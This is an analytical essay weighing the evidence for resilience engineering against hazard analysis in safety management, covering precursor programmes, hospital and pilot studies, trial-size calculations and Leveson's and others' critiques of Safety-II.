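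The critics are right that a general count of small failures can fall without large ones becoming less likely. If the paint factory issues better gloves and halves the number of cut hands, the tank is as likely to overflow as before. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues make the underlying point in a different debate, arguing that comparing likelihoods makes sense only between similar hazards.

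The nuclear figures are also evidence against a fixed ratio of small events to large accidents. Sattison reports that there were no fewer precursors per year in 1980–1981 than in 1969–1979, but the estimated frequency of core damage was about fourteen times lower. He attributes the lower risk partly to more reliable systems and added protection, which made a precursor less likely to grow into a large accident.

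Heinrich's defenders can fairly reply that he wrote about similar accidents, and that people who lump together cut fingers and explosions have misused him. The question is then whether a particular small event shares a causal path with a particular disaster. An assessor can settle this case by case by asking what else would have had to go wrong for the small event to become the large one. The sunken floats would also have needed an inattentive driver and a leaking wall. No further failures would have turned a cut hand into a disaster, so it does not belong in *p*.

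### What a quiet period means

An organisation that has had no reports for a year may have few precursors or may be missing them. It cannot tell which from the count, because the count depends only on the product *pd*. Three reports a year could come from three events that staff always notice or from thirty that they notice one time in ten.

To separate them, the organisation needs a second way of finding events. Suppose an emergency department's staff reported 20 near misses last year, and an independent audit of patient records found 15, of which 5 were also among the reports. The staff had reported a third of what the audit found, so *d* is roughly one third and the true total is about 60. The true total is higher if the two methods tend to miss the same events, as they would if night staff neither reported near misses nor kept full records.

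The nuclear programme's record is more reassuring. It lists no significant precursors after 2002, but analysts have kept finding minor ones every year, so the detection still works. If they had found no precursors of any kind, the record would be harder to interpret. Hunter concludes from the absence of rising trends that the industry's risk management and the NRC's oversight remain effective, but with about seven precursors a year, the statistical test could easily miss a moderate rise. Sattison adds that the programme's reports should not be used to infer overall risk trends, because the selection criteria and models changed so often up to the late 1990s. The NRC nevertheless sees a large fall since 1969, though it warns that early analysts probably undercounted precursors and may have overestimated the risk of some.

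Even well-known near misses can support opposite conclusions. Leveson and colleagues note that the political scientist Scott Sagan's collection of near misses with nuclear weapons could show either how lucky people had been or how well the system's defences had worked. Checking which safeguards remained when each event stopped helps to decide between the two. People were lucky if one more failure would have set off a weapon, but the defences deserve the credit if five independent safeguards remained.

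### Questions for a claim to have learned

An assessor who hears that an organisation learns from its failures can ask:

- Which accident should this learning prevent, and which smaller events share its path? A general count of incidents does not answer this.
- How many of those events happened last year, here and at similar organisations? A company with two sites may need its competitors' records to have enough precursors to learn from.
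- What share of events does the organisation miss, and how does it know? An answer needs a second source, such as an audit, recordings or an inspector.
- How long did the last repair take, from the event to the final change at every site, and did the system keep running meanwhile?
- Who may decide that a signal is harmless, and on what evidence? "It has happened before and nothing came of it" describes the foam strikes.
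- Which events did not fit the hazard analysis, and what did the analysts change as a result?
- How many warnings did the organisation act on that came to nothing? If there were none, it is probably waiting for certainty.
- Could the disaster be the first event of its kind? If there may be no survivable precursor, or no time to repair anything after one, the safety case should give learning no credit for that hazard and rely on prevention and containment that are in place from the start.

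## Weighing the evidence that resilience engineering improves safety

An assessor can put those questions to one company. Whether resilience engineering makes organisations safer in general is a matter for research, and the answer depends on which of three claims someone is making:

- People adapt to situations that nobody planned for, and so prevent accidents.
- Organisations can increase their adaptive capacity on purpose.
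- Increasing adaptive capacity reduces harm.

Researchers have plenty of evidence that people adapt, a little that training helps them adapt better, and very little on whether it reduces harm. People may adapt well without anyone knowing how to teach adaptation. A hospital may also teach its staff to adapt and still harm as many patients as before, perhaps because most harm on its wards has familiar causes.

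### What the reviews found

At least five reviews cover the field's publications. *Resilient health care* (Ellis, Churruca and colleagues) and *Resilient Health Care* (Iflaifel, Lim and colleagues) both cover health care, so their figures overlap. *Investigating resilience in emergency management* (Son, Sasangohar and colleagues, 2020) covers disaster response. *Safety and reliability in aviation* (Muecklich, Sikora and colleagues, 2023) compares how aviation researchers use Perrow's theory of normal accidents, high-reliability theory and resilience engineering. The most recent of the five, *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well within healthcare* (Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues, 2025), covers only practical tools.

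| Review | Period | Works included | Works most likely to contain a controlled test or a measured outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellis and colleagues | Up to October 2018 | 197, of which 81 empirical | 7 experimental |
| Iflaifel and colleagues | 1982 to April 2019 | 36 | 7 with mixed methods; the other 29 were qualitative |
| Son and colleagues | 1990 to 2019 | 55, of which 46 empirical | 8 with quantitative results |
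| Muecklich and colleagues | 1984 to April 2021 | 77, of which 43 used resilience engineering | 14 quantitative and 18 mixed, across all three theories |
| Birkeli and colleagues | 2000 to February 2023 | 22, of which 17 empirical | 3 with objective measures |

In the largest review, 116 of the 197 works (58.9 per cent) were non-empirical, mostly conceptual discussions and commentaries. Only seven (3.6 per cent) were experimental, and two of those reported the same study. The share of controlled experiments may be lower, since an experiment may lack a comparison group. In 48 of the 81 empirical works, researchers used resilience to interpret their findings, which can illustrate the theory but can hardly refute it.

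Studies that measure accident outcomes are rarer still. Birkeli and colleagues found three objective measures: cardiac arrests, antibiotic use and the number of reports of incidents that did not harm patients. Only cardiac arrests are a direct measure of harm, so only one of the 17 empirical studies (6 per cent) had an outcome of the kind a regulator would want.

The aviation figures need care because the "quantitative" studies include simulations and models that estimate resilience without counting accidents. Muecklich and colleagues did a scoping review, which maps a literature without grading its quality. Of the 77 works they reviewed, 17 were about air traffic control alone and only one was about aircraft maintenance alone, so even the descriptive research barely covers some parts of the industry.

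Reviewers inside the field recognise that more testing is needed. Barasa, Mbau and Gilson (2018), in *What Is Resilience and How Can It Be Nurtured?*, called for studies that test the attributes they had collected from earlier research on organisations. Iflaifel and colleagues wrote that researchers still needed to develop, test and evaluate interventions.

### Whether people adapt and so prevent accidents

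Observation and interviews are good ways to find out whether people adapt. Birkeli and colleagues describe a study at three large British teaching hospitals in which researchers asked staff, as they carried out each step of a blood transfusion, about their biggest or most recent difficulty and what they had done about it. Staff usually adapted because of understaffing, gaps in training or trouble with equipment. They could not remove these causes, so they adjusted another part of the work that they could control. The Taiwanese hospitals that treated the water-park burns did the same on a larger scale.

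Showing that an adaptation prevented an accident is harder, because someone has to know what would have happened without it. This is easy at the paint factory, where the tank would plainly have overflowed. But many cases in studies of everyday work are less clear. For example, a nurse who borrows a colleague from the next ward to check a patient's identity may have prevented a fatal transfusion or merely saved five minutes.

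Adaptations can also go wrong, and researchers who set out to study successful work will miss many of those cases. In the 2005 NASA report, flight crews coped well with few of the emergencies that had no checklist. One reason may be that people are worst at adapting in the first moments of a surprise. In a 2026 simulator study, *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, the more severely an event startled pilots, the more slowly they reacted in a secondary listening task. The link did not hold when the researchers compared whole scenarios, where differences in workload or manual control probably mattered more.

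The evidence therefore supports the claim that people constantly adapt and that some adaptations prevent accidents. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many accidents adaptations prevent or cause. An assessor who wants to rely on adaptation for a particular hazard needs evidence about that hazard.

### Whether organisations can increase adaptive capacity on purpose

The clearest support comes from a flight simulator experiment. *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2018) reports on 20 pilots who flew a simulated aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. Ten practised responding to control problems that varied and came without warning, while the other ten practised the same responses in a predictable way. When all 20 then faced a surprise scenario, the pilots whose training had been unpredictable did better.

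This study is stronger than most in the field because it had a comparison group, but it was small. An experiment with ten people in each group has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations. That is large enough for the average person in one group to outperform about 90 per cent of the other. Experiments this small also tend to overestimate the differences they do find.

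The training also prepared pilots for a limited kind of surprise, which Lanir calls situational. They knew that aircraft can become hard to control, but not which problem would come or when. The experiment does not show whether varied practice would help people whose whole picture of the situation is wrong, or how long the advantage lasts. It is still relevant to safety because, according to *Using Unpredictability and Variety in Pilot Training to Improve Performance*, loss of control in flight is the most common cause of fatal accidents in commercial aviation.

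Attempts in hospitals have produced weaker results. In a Swedish neonatal unit, staff met for five to ten minutes in the afternoon to discuss what had gone well and how they had managed it. Birkeli and colleagues report that most measures of safety culture did not differ before and after. Staff gave many examples of responding and learning, few of anticipating and only one of monitoring. This pattern is much as one would expect from Hollnagel's guess about where organisations put their effort.

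The most careful hospital test so far concerns Learning from Excellence, a programme that began in Birmingham in 2014. Staff report a colleague's good work, the colleague receives the report, and a small team examines selected cases for lessons. A Norwegian university hospital introduced the programme in November 2022 in the unit that looks after patients as they wake from anaesthesia. In *No effect of learning from excellence on patient safety culture*, Birkeli, Thomas and colleagues (2026) compared nurses' answers to an annual staff survey in the two years before the introduction with those in the two years after. The comparison group was a surgical intensive care unit in the same hospital that had not introduced the programme. There were 255 responses from the first unit and 394 from the second.

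Relative to the comparison unit, scores for work engagement, teamwork and working conditions rose slightly and the score for safety climate fell slightly, but none of the changes was statistically significant. One reason may be that the nurses thought those who never received a report could feel unappreciated or left out. The lead author had been an external consultant to the team that introduced the programme, so she had no obvious motive to find that it failed.

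The data do not show that the programme had no effect. The odds of a positive answer about teamwork rose by a factor of 1.34 relative to the comparison unit, and the published standard error implies a 95 per cent range from 0.86 to 2.10, so the odds could have fallen slightly or doubled. The model also implies that about 90 per cent of answers on safety climate were already positive before the programme, which left little room for improvement. The survey had no question about learning from successful work, and the comparison unit took on more staff during the study, which may have hidden a gain.

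This study measured very different things from the earlier ones. In one earlier survey, 93 per cent of staff agreed that reporting excellence could improve morale, and 87 per cent that it could improve care. The 2026 paper cites a review of similar programmes in which 12 of 14 outcomes assessed through interviews and other qualitative methods were positive, but only 7 of 40 quantitative outcomes improved significantly. An assessor should treat staff approval of a programme as evidence that staff will take part in it, and seek separate evidence that they now adapt better.

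### Whether increasing it reduces harm

The study that measured cardiac arrests took place in a British acute medical unit. In a scheme called "save of the month", staff from several professions identified why a case had gone well. They then tried to make those factors more reliable, testing and refining the steps in daily safety briefings. The rate of cardiac arrests fell by more than half, but the exact size of the fall is unclear because the 2025 review by Birkeli and colleagues gives the rates in mismatched units, as 4.3 per 100 and 1.1 per 1,000.

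The result comes from comparing the unit with its own past. Hospitals often start an improvement scheme after a bad spell, when the rate would probably fall anyway. Doctors may also have begun to decide earlier which patients not to resuscitate, which lowers the count without saving anyone. Comparing the unit with a similar one without the scheme would have helped rule out these explanations.

A children's intensive care unit in Britain used excellence reports to praise staff whose prescribing met a gold standard or who gave new antibiotics promptly. Its use of antimicrobial drugs fell by 6.5 per cent, and its use of meropenem, a powerful antibiotic that hospitals try to hold in reserve, fell by 17.6 per cent. Lower use can slow the spread of resistant bacteria, but it does not show that fewer children came to harm. Praising people for meeting a standard is also closer to Safety-I than to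 adapting when the standard does not fit. The reviewers rated both studies as high quality, but they assessed each study against criteria for its own type of design, so even a well-conducted before-and-after comparison remains open to the objections above.

At least one field trial has tested the strong form of the claim, that adaptation can replace prior rules and analysis. Safety Science Innovation Lab's *The Woolworths Project* (2017) describes how researchers at Griffith University in Australia worked with a supermarket chain to find out "what happens when you take the rules away", starting with a pilot in seven stores. However, supermarket staff mostly risk cuts, strains and falls. Even if injuries did not rise, that would be weak evidence that a chemical plant could drop its rules, because the accidents those rules guard against might not happen for decades.

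None of these studies shows that an organisation did less harm after a measured increase in its adaptive capacity. The railway study, which looked at a single past failure, does not show this either.

### Why good evidence is hard to get

Safe industries have too few accidents to compare. EUROCONTROL's figure for 2012 was two accidents per million flights. Suppose half the world's airlines adopted a programme that halved this rate. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false positive, the number of flights needed in each group, in millions, is roughly:

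7.84 × (2 + 1) / (2 − 1)² ≈ 23.5

Here 7.84 allows for the two chances of error, and 2 and 1 are the accident rates per million flights. The formula treats accidents as independent. The two groups together would need 47 million flights, about 15 months of world traffic at the 2012 level. If the programme prevented only one accident in five, the groups would need about 350 million flights, more than nine years of traffic. Over nine years, airlines in both groups would change their aircraft, training and procedures, which would make the programme's effect hard to isolate.

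Successful adaptation is also rarely recorded; the driver who closed the valve, for example, had no form to fill in. Hospitals collect incident reports, but *Seeking systems-based facilitators of safety and healthcare resilience* points out that analysts traditionally read them for what went wrong. At a medical centre in Yokohama, 88 per cent of reports concerned incidents that had caused patients no substantial harm, and some of these must describe how someone caught the problem. But staff chose which events to report, so a count of recoveries in these reports would partly measure their willingness to report.

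Studies also measure different things, and nearly every questionnaire study of resilience uses its own instrument. In emergency management, Son and colleagues found that some researchers define resilience as recovery after a disruption, while others include prevention and preparation. Iflaifel and colleagues could not pool the numerical results of the studies they reviewed because the designs differed too much. Even the rate of harm in hospitals is uncertain. *Learning does not just happen* puts it at 5 to 10 per cent of patients, with reports as high as 24 per cent, and Birkeli and colleagues give 3 to 16 per cent.

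The choice of participants can also bias the evidence. In the Dutch project *Room for resilience*, researchers worked with six teams in three hospitals that were already interested in Safety-II, and selected the teams partly for their motivation. This was sensible for a qualitative study of how hospitals hold staff to account, but a trial that recruited teams this way would probably overestimate the programme's effect in an ordinary hospital, because motivated teams tend to improve no matter which programme they try.

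### How the evidence for hazard analysis compares

Supporters of resilience engineering sometimes argue from the record of the older approach, Safety-I. *Learning does not just happen* reports that the rate of harm in hospitals has held steady for two decades despite many safety efforts, and suggests this could mean that Safety-I methods such as root cause analysis and checklists are inadequate. A steady rate cannot show that they are, because hospitals may now treat older and sicker patients with riskier procedures, in which case an unchanged rate would be an achievement. Staff were also adapting throughout those two decades, so the same figures could count equally against adaptation. Root cause analysis also takes place after an event, so its record is little evidence of how well hazard analysis works.

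It is hard to show that hazard analysis lowers accident rates, for some of the same reasons. Regulators require hazard analysis of every nuclear plant and aircraft manufacturer they license, so there is no comparison group. Sattison's estimates show a large fall in the risk of core damage in the early 1980s, but they come from models that are themselves a kind of hazard analysis, and plants made many changes in those years.

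One of the few controlled comparisons is a 2026 study of nursing, *Impact of a dual-prevention nursing risk-management system on in-hospital adverse events*. Over two years, 19 of 60 patients under ordinary care suffered an adverse event, compared with 7 of 60 under the new system. The odds were about 71 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 25 to 89 per cent. This looks stronger than any hospital result for resilience engineering. But the groups were small, patients' complaints counted as adverse events alongside falls and infections, and a risk-management system involves more than hazard analysis, so we can't assume that another hospital would see a similar reduction.

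One advantage of hazard analysis is that engineers can test the protections it leads to without waiting for accidents. At the paint factory, they could run the tank up to the cut-off 500 times. If the cut-off failed once, and drivers would otherwise overfill the tank four times a year, the factory could expect an overflow about once in 125 years. This estimate rests on a measured failure rate and a count of ordinary events. But it holds only for the causes on the list, and the switch to a lighter solvent would invalidate it.

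Drills are the nearest equivalent for adaptive capacity. An organisation can run many of them and count how often staff cope, as Landman and colleagues did with a single scenario. But drills cover only the surprises their organisers can imagine, and nobody knows how closely those resemble real ones. For listed hazards, an assessor therefore has good reason to trust tested protections more than the ability to adapt. For unlisted hazards, neither approach has strong evidence. The case for adaptive capacity there rests mainly on the argument that a prepared team should do better than an unprepared one, which the experiment with pilots modestly supports.

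### A study that could settle the question

Hospital wards are a good place to test whether increasing adaptive capacity reduces harm. Iflaifel and colleagues report that about 10 per cent of hospital patients suffer an adverse event, so researchers would not have to wait decades for a result. Large trials are also feasible. *Evaluating an intervention to improve the safety and experience of transitions* sets out a randomised trial in 40 English wards, with at least 5,440 patients and unplanned readmission as its main outcome.

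The study would need to go through these steps:

1. Researchers help every ward bring its hazard analysis and procedures up to the same standard. This matches the weak form of the claim, in which adaptation complements analysis.
2. They assign wards to two groups at random. Half receive the programme, with unannounced drills that vary each time, authority for any nurse to call for help early, and practice in managing a reserve. The other half spend the same hours on ordinary training, because any extra attention might improve care.
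3. Six months later, every ward faces a drill that neither group has seen, and observers who do not know which group a ward belongs to score it.
4. Over the following months, reviewers who also do not know the groups read patients' records and count adverse events. They mark those that arose in situations the ward's procedures did not cover.

Counting harm from records matters because the programme might make staff report more incidents, which would make a safer ward look more dangerous. Measuring performance in the drill shows whether the programme increased adaptive capacity. If drill performance improves and harm falls, the claim has strong support. If drill performance improves but harm does not change, the wards can adapt better but something else limits their safety. A fall in harm without better drill performance would suggest that the programme had some other effect.

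To calculate the size of the trial, suppose that the programme reduces adverse events from 10 to 8 per cent of patients. If patients were independent of one another, each group would need:

7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.10 − 0.08)² ≈ 3,200 patients

But patients on the same ward share staff and habits, so each additional patient adds less information. The usual correction multiplies the required number of patients by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of patients per ward and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between wards. With 136 patients per ward, as in the English trial, and an assumed ρ of 0.01, the correction is 2.35. Each group then needs about 7,500 patients, or 56 wards.

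| Outcome | Rate without the programme | Rate with it | Wards needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any adverse event | 10% | 8% | 112 |
| Any adverse event | 10% | 5% | 16 |
| Adverse event in a situation outside the procedures | 2% | 1.6% | 600 |
| Adverse event in a situation outside the procedures | 2% | 1% | 80 |

The 2 per cent assumes that one adverse event in five arises outside the procedures, a guess that a pilot study would have to check. The last two rows are the fairer test, because resilience engineering is meant to help most with events that nobody planned for, but detecting a modest benefit there would take 600 wards. A trial of 112 wards could detect a modest fall in all harm, though such a fall might come from better handling of familiar problems.

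Some hospitals would refuse to join a trial if they might receive only ordinary training. A stepped-wedge trial avoids this by introducing the programme to every ward in a random order, so that wards still waiting serve as the comparison. Two Australian teams have planned such trials on related questions. *Implementation evaluation of an evidence-informed hospital inpatient nursing framework (HIRAID® Inpatient)* covers 35 wards and examines how nurses recognise and respond to patients who are getting worse. *The ACCELERATE Plus (assessment and communication excellence for safe patient outcomes)* trial covers 24 wards and aims to reduce emergency calls, unplanned intensive care admissions, falls and pressure injuries. Both programmes introduce a structured way of assessing patients, so supporters of Safety-I and Safety-II could each claim a good result as evidence for their approach. A trial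 of resilience engineering would have to give structured procedures to every ward to distinguish the effects of the two approaches.

The design can also make the programme look harmful if a severe flu season strikes after most wards have started it. Researchers can adjust for calendar time, but they then need more wards.

A much smaller study could test whether organisations can increase adaptive capacity on purpose. If 63 teams trained with varied surprises and 63 trained in the usual way, comparing their performance in an unfamiliar drill would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, if one existed. Nuclear operators and airlines could run such a study with the simulators they already have. They could not check the result against a count of disasters, so they would still have to judge how far success in a simulator carries over to a real emergency.

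## Judging the objections to the foundations

Until someone runs such studies, the case for resilience engineering rests largely on argument, and several safety researchers think the argument is unsound. Nancy Leveson, who co-edited the field's first book, wrote the longest critique in *Safety III* (2020) and applied it to health care in a new version in 2026. Other objections come from risk science, sociology, occupational safety and process safety, which deals with fires, explosions and toxic releases at industrial plants.

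An objection can defeat one of the field's slogans and still leave standing the weak form of its claim, that adaptation must complement analysis.

### Whether anyone practises Safety-I

Hollnagel presents Safety-I as the usual way of managing safety. Leveson replies that she has not come across it in 40 years of work on aircraft, spacecraft, weapons and chemical plants. Engineers in these industries look for hazards during design and remove them where they can, and accident investigation is a small part of the job. Leveson therefore calls Safety-I a straw man. Hollnagel writes in his 2014 book, for example, that ordinary risk assessment assumes designers can foresee everything that might go wrong. Leveson says she has never met an engineer who believed this, and that engineers have a phrase, "unknown unknowns", for what they have missed.

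Hollnagel has a partial answer, since his definition of "reactive" also covers responding to an identified risk. But Leveson is right that this stretches the word. An engineer who redesigns a valve because it might fail is acting before the failure, and an assessor learns very little from a label that covers both that redesign and an accident investigation.

Leveson also overstates her case. In the 2020 paper she writes that health care has put much of its effort into investigating harm after it occurs, and that workplace safety comes closest to Hollnagel's description. *Resilience Engineering – Theoretical and Practical Reflections on a 20-Year Journey* (Herrera, Praetorius and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers in the field, describes traditional health care in similar terms. Leveson also concedes that most engineers still explain accidents as chains of failures, as Hollnagel says.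 His description therefore fits workplace safety, parts of health care and the way most engineers explain accidents, but not the way engineers in aviation or defence prevent them.

Hollnagel and Leveson have also misdescribed each other's methods. Hollnagel called Leveson's model of accidents linear, although it is built around feedback loops. Leveson wrote in 2026 that the Safety-II literature offers no way to anticipate events, but analysts use Hollnagel's FRAM to look for dangerous combinations that have not yet harmed anyone.

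A company that claims to have moved from Safety-I to Safety-II should therefore say which activities it has stopped. Hollnagel's own wording gives some reason to ask, since Leveson quotes a passage from *Safety-II in Practice* in which he wants efforts at prevention "replaced by efforts to ensure as far as possible that everything goes well". The white papers he co-wrote call for combining the two approaches, and an assessor should require the company to do so.

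### Whether "things that go right" can guide anyone

Leveson's second objection is that "going right" is vague. Hollnagel writes that it should matter more that things go right than that things do not go wrong. But a chemical plant can meet its daily quota while releasing toxic waste, so more things can go right and more can go wrong on the same day. If "going right" means meeting the quota, Hollnagel's claim is alarming because it ranks production above preventing pollution. If it means having no accident, the claim is that avoiding accidents matters more than avoiding accidents.

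The EUROCONTROL white paper suggests a reply, since for a fixed number of operations, having the most successes means having the fewest failures. This works for flights if each one either lands safely or does not, but it fails when one operation has several outcomes, as a shift at the chemical plant does. Hollnagel's fuller definition, quoted in *The Emperor has no clothes* (Cooper, 2020), uses the phrase "intended and acceptable outcomes". That would exclude the polluting shift, but only once someone has said which outcomes are unacceptable, which amounts to listing losses. It follows, as Leveson concludes, that nobody can say what going right means for safety without first saying what the hazards are.

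Cooper adds that Hollnagel regularly changes his definition. He reports that in 2020 Hollnagel announced a further step, "synesis", which merges safety, quality and production into one management system. The idea has some appeal because people at work have to weigh all three. But with a single measure of success, strong production in a given month could hide poor safety.

The objection is right that the phrase doesn't work as a goal or a measure, and a safety case should not use it as either. The advice to study ordinary work still holds, because an organisation can state exactly what it wants to know about that work. The paint factory could ask how many deliveries ended with the solvent below the mark, and whether the driver or the cut-off had stopped each one.

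### Whether success teaches the wrong lesson

According to Leveson, most major accidents result from the overconfidence that success brings. When nothing bad happens, people lower their estimate of the risk, though the risk itself stays the same. They may then act in ways that increase it. Operators used the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine hundreds of times before a design flaw, combined with changes in how they worked, led to a massive overdose.

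She also cites the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, a former colleague of Hollnagel's, who argued that people trying to work efficiently drift towards the boundary of safe behaviour. They cannot see the boundary while everything goes well. A nurse who skips a step and harms nobody concludes that the step is unnecessary.

NASA's managers drew the same kind of lesson from the foam strikes. The objection is therefore strong against anyone who treats a run of good results as proof of safety, but weaker against studies of how good results come about, such as the FRAM analysis of the waiting room.

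Critics of Safety-II also give a statistical reason to study uneventful work. Ale, Hartford and Slater (2019), in *Variability*, point out that investigators know about the deviations that preceded accidents but rarely know how common the same deviations are when nothing happens. Suppose investigators found that the driver had left the hose in 12 of 20 solvent spills. If observers then saw drivers leave the hose in 600 of 1,000 deliveries that ended well, the share would be 60 per cent in both groups, and leaving the hose would not explain why those 20 went wrong. If they saw it in only 60 of 1,000, it would be ten times as common before a spill. Ale and colleagues warn that such figures are very hard to get, and one project they describe needed extensive surveys of workers.

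Successes are therefore informative when compared with failures. Herrera and colleagues cite a similar criticism, that nobody can study what goes well without understanding what goes wrong. They also note that, of the field's two main theories, Safety-II is about what goes well and Woods's is about events that push a system to its limits. Leveson's objection thus applies more to Hollnagel than to Woods, who warns that smooth performance may hide a growing disturbance. A company that says it learns from success should be able to name the failures it compares its successes with.

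### Leveson's alternative

Leveson treats safety as a control problem. In her accident model, STAMP, a loss happens when controls fail to keep a system out of a hazardous state. A controller acts on a process, gets feedback and adjusts, as a thermostat does with a heater. People, devices, departments and regulators can all be controllers, and higher-level controllers set limits for lower-level ones. An accident can happen without a broken part, because a controller can do the wrong thing when its feedback is late or its model of the process is out of date.

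She illustrates this with a real case in which a nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery and the patient came to harm. An ordinary investigation would have named the nurse's omission as the root cause. But the nurse had never given the drug in similar cases, and this had done no harm. This operation was new to the hospital and did require the drug, and nobody had told the nurse. The handover between doctor and nurse included no question about the drug, and the electronic record did not show who was responsible for giving it. Investigators applied Leveson's approach only after the same thing had happened three times.

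STPA, short for System-Theoretic Process Analysis, applies the model before anything has gone wrong. Leveson and John Thomas set it out in a 2018 handbook in four steps, which would look like this for the solvent tank:

1. Define the losses and hazards. The loss is a fire that injures people, and the hazard is solvent outside the tank. The analyst turns the hazard into a constraint, here that solvent must stay in the tank or behind the wall.
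2. Draw the control structure. The driver runs the pump and watches the gauge, the cut-off can stop the pump, engineers choose the floats, and the purchasing department chooses the solvent. The drawing shows who can act on what and what feedback each of them gets.
3. Ask how each control action could be unsafe. A controller may not act when it should, act when it should not, act too early or too late, or stop too soon or too late. For example, purchasing might order a new solvent before an engineer has approved it.
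4. Work out why that could happen. Purchasing may not know that density matters, because nobody has told them what the floats need. The remedy is a rule that no new solvent arrives until an engineer has compared its density with the floats' rating.

STPA would have caught the sunken floats if the analyst had included the purchasing department in the diagram. As with FRAM, nobody examines what the model leaves out. FRAM starts with everyday activities and is used to examine how their variations might combine, while STPA starts with losses and is used to identify which controls would have to be inadequate for them to occur. STPA is therefore easier to audit, since every finding traces back to a loss, but it may miss an activity that nobody thinks of as a control.

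The strongest safety record Leveson cites comes from System Safety, the older practice on which she built her own approach. Until 1963 the US Navy lost a submarine about every two to three years in peacetime. After the loss of the USS *Thresher* that year, it set up a programme called SUBSAFE to deal with a single hazard, flooding that a submarine cannot control or recover from. By 2020 the Navy had gone 57 years without losing a submarine in the programme. At the earlier rate it would have lost between 19 and 28. Submarines changed a great deal over those years, and the programme included audits, training and work on safety culture, so the improvement cannot be credited to hazard analysis alone. Still, resilience engineering has no comparable record. Neither does STPA in health care, where Leveson lists more than twenty applications of her approach as promising but gives no rates of harm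 before and after.

### Whether relying on people is a design failure

According to a blunt summary on the blog Surfing Complexity, Leveson holds that engineers have not done their job if their system depends on human adaptation to be safe. On this view, every rescue, such as the driver's hand on the valve, shows that the design left a hazard uncontrolled.

Leveson's papers are milder. She writes that engineers keep people in systems because people can handle events that nobody foresaw, and that the US aviation regulator resists single-pilot cockpits on safety grounds. She objects that proponents of Safety-II expect people to adapt without asking whether the system allows it. Drawing on Rasmussen, she argues that people can adapt successfully only if they can tell that something has gone wrong, get accurate information in time to prevent the loss, and have an effective action available.

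At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, the tsunami flooded the basement that housed the electrical equipment. The operators were well trained and tried to respond, but they had lost both power and instruments, and their ability to adapt could not make up for where the designers had put the equipment. For the same reason, hospitals install backup generators rather than count on nurses to improvise without electricity.

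The driver at the tank met all three conditions. He knew how long a delivery should take, he noticed the delay in time, and he could reach the valve. But the design had provided only the valve, and his own experience let him judge the delivery time and notice the delay.

Resilience engineers would answer that adaptation is inevitable because every design has gaps. Leveson largely agrees, conceding that designing for unforeseen events may not always be possible and that resilience "will always be limited". Woods insists that a unit needs its capacity in place before trouble starts, which is close to her three conditions. The objection therefore fails in its strong form, because no design controls every hazard, but its milder form holds and gives an assessor three questions to ask wherever a safety argument relies on people. Leveson also concludes that the limits of resilience should influence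 whether people build an extremely dangerous system and how much autonomy they give it.

### Whether trust in coping weakens prevention

Ale and colleagues object, from the standpoint of process safety, that managers who believe people will cope will put less effort into measures that keep a plant out of danger. Coping also works by trial, error and correction, so the error has to come first, and in a chemical plant it may kill people. They add that society is resilient in the sense that it can rebuild a collapsed motorway bridge, but this does not make a bridge with a significant chance of collapse safe enough.

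The bridge example is an argument against calling recovery "resilience", but Woods already separates rebound from the capacities he cares about. The critics' example of a rusting storage tank is harder to answer. If a company puts off repainting a white tank, a little rust seems harmless, and some years later everybody is used to the tank being brown. People who live with a deviation long enough stop seeing it as one, and a culture that praises adjustment may speed this up.

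Ale and colleagues offer no data showing that trust in coping has weakened prevention anywhere. The mechanism is still plausible, and Woods's own theory implies it, because he holds that money spent on the capacity to stretch is not available for everyday capacity. Herrera and colleagues summarise Dekker's warnings about related traps. One is praising flexibility and then holding front-line workers accountable for safety. Another is assuming that local adaptations serve safety, when in fishing, for example, flexibility goes with accepting danger.

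Hollnagel's requirement that hardware designers take every practicable precaution answers the objection in principle. To check whether a particular company meets that requirement, an assessor can compare its spending on maintenance, barriers and inspections before and after it adopted Safety-II, and look for any decision in which managers gave the staff's ability to cope as a reason for not fitting a barrier.

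Ale and colleagues want to keep Safety-II and use the strengths of each approach to cover the weaknesses of the other. They accept that people often have to bend rules to keep work moving, which is why workers can protest by following every rule exactly. They also think Safety-II may be better suited to systems that use artificial intelligence, because such systems change as they learn, though they warn that this learning also makes it less certain what a system will do next.

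### Whether risk has to mean a probability

In 2008 Hollnagel contrasted his approach with tabulating errors and calculating failure probabilities. Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger, argues that risk need not mean probabilities drawn from past data. A risk analysis can describe what might happen, how uncertain people are about it, and how good the knowledge behind their judgement is. If he is right, resilience engineers have contrasted their work with only one narrow kind of risk analysis.

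Leveson makes a similar point from engineering. Risk is usually defined as a combination of severity and likelihood, and she objects that this definition rules out every other way of assessing it. System Safety relies mainly on qualitative methods, because engineers have to make the important design decisions before they have any figures. She also distrusts the later figures, because they are often based on the assumptions that failures are random and independent and that testing is perfect.

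The practice Hollnagel attacked does exist, however. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission scores precursors by the chance that they would have led to core damage. Leveson reports that NASA, particularly after the loss of Columbia, replaced much of its System Safety practice with probabilistic methods from the nuclear industry.

At the paint factory, an analyst using Aven's approach could have flagged the floats' dependence on the solvent's density as poorly understood without giving the failure a probability. This partly answers Woods's point about surprise. But a broader idea of risk cannot help with an assumption that nobody has noticed, so people who can respond are still needed. Aven's objection refutes the contrast between resilience and risk analysis, but not the weak form of the claim.

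### Whether the field has said anything new or tested it

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins objects that resilience engineering adds little to earlier high-reliability research. He is mostly right about its observations, and Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods openly build on the Berkeley group's findings. But Woods's account of saturation, which considers how early a unit must call for help, goes beyond that research, as do FRAM and the assessment grid.

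Who had the ideas first does not matter to an assessor, but if they are the same ideas, they share the weaknesses of the older evidence, which came from organisations that researchers had chosen for their good records. Leveson claims that some organisations that followed high-reliability principles "religiously" had some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years, citing the inquiries into the Texas City refinery explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. She does not say how many others followed the principles and had no accident, so her claim is a reason not to treat the principles as sufficient, but not evidence that they do harm.

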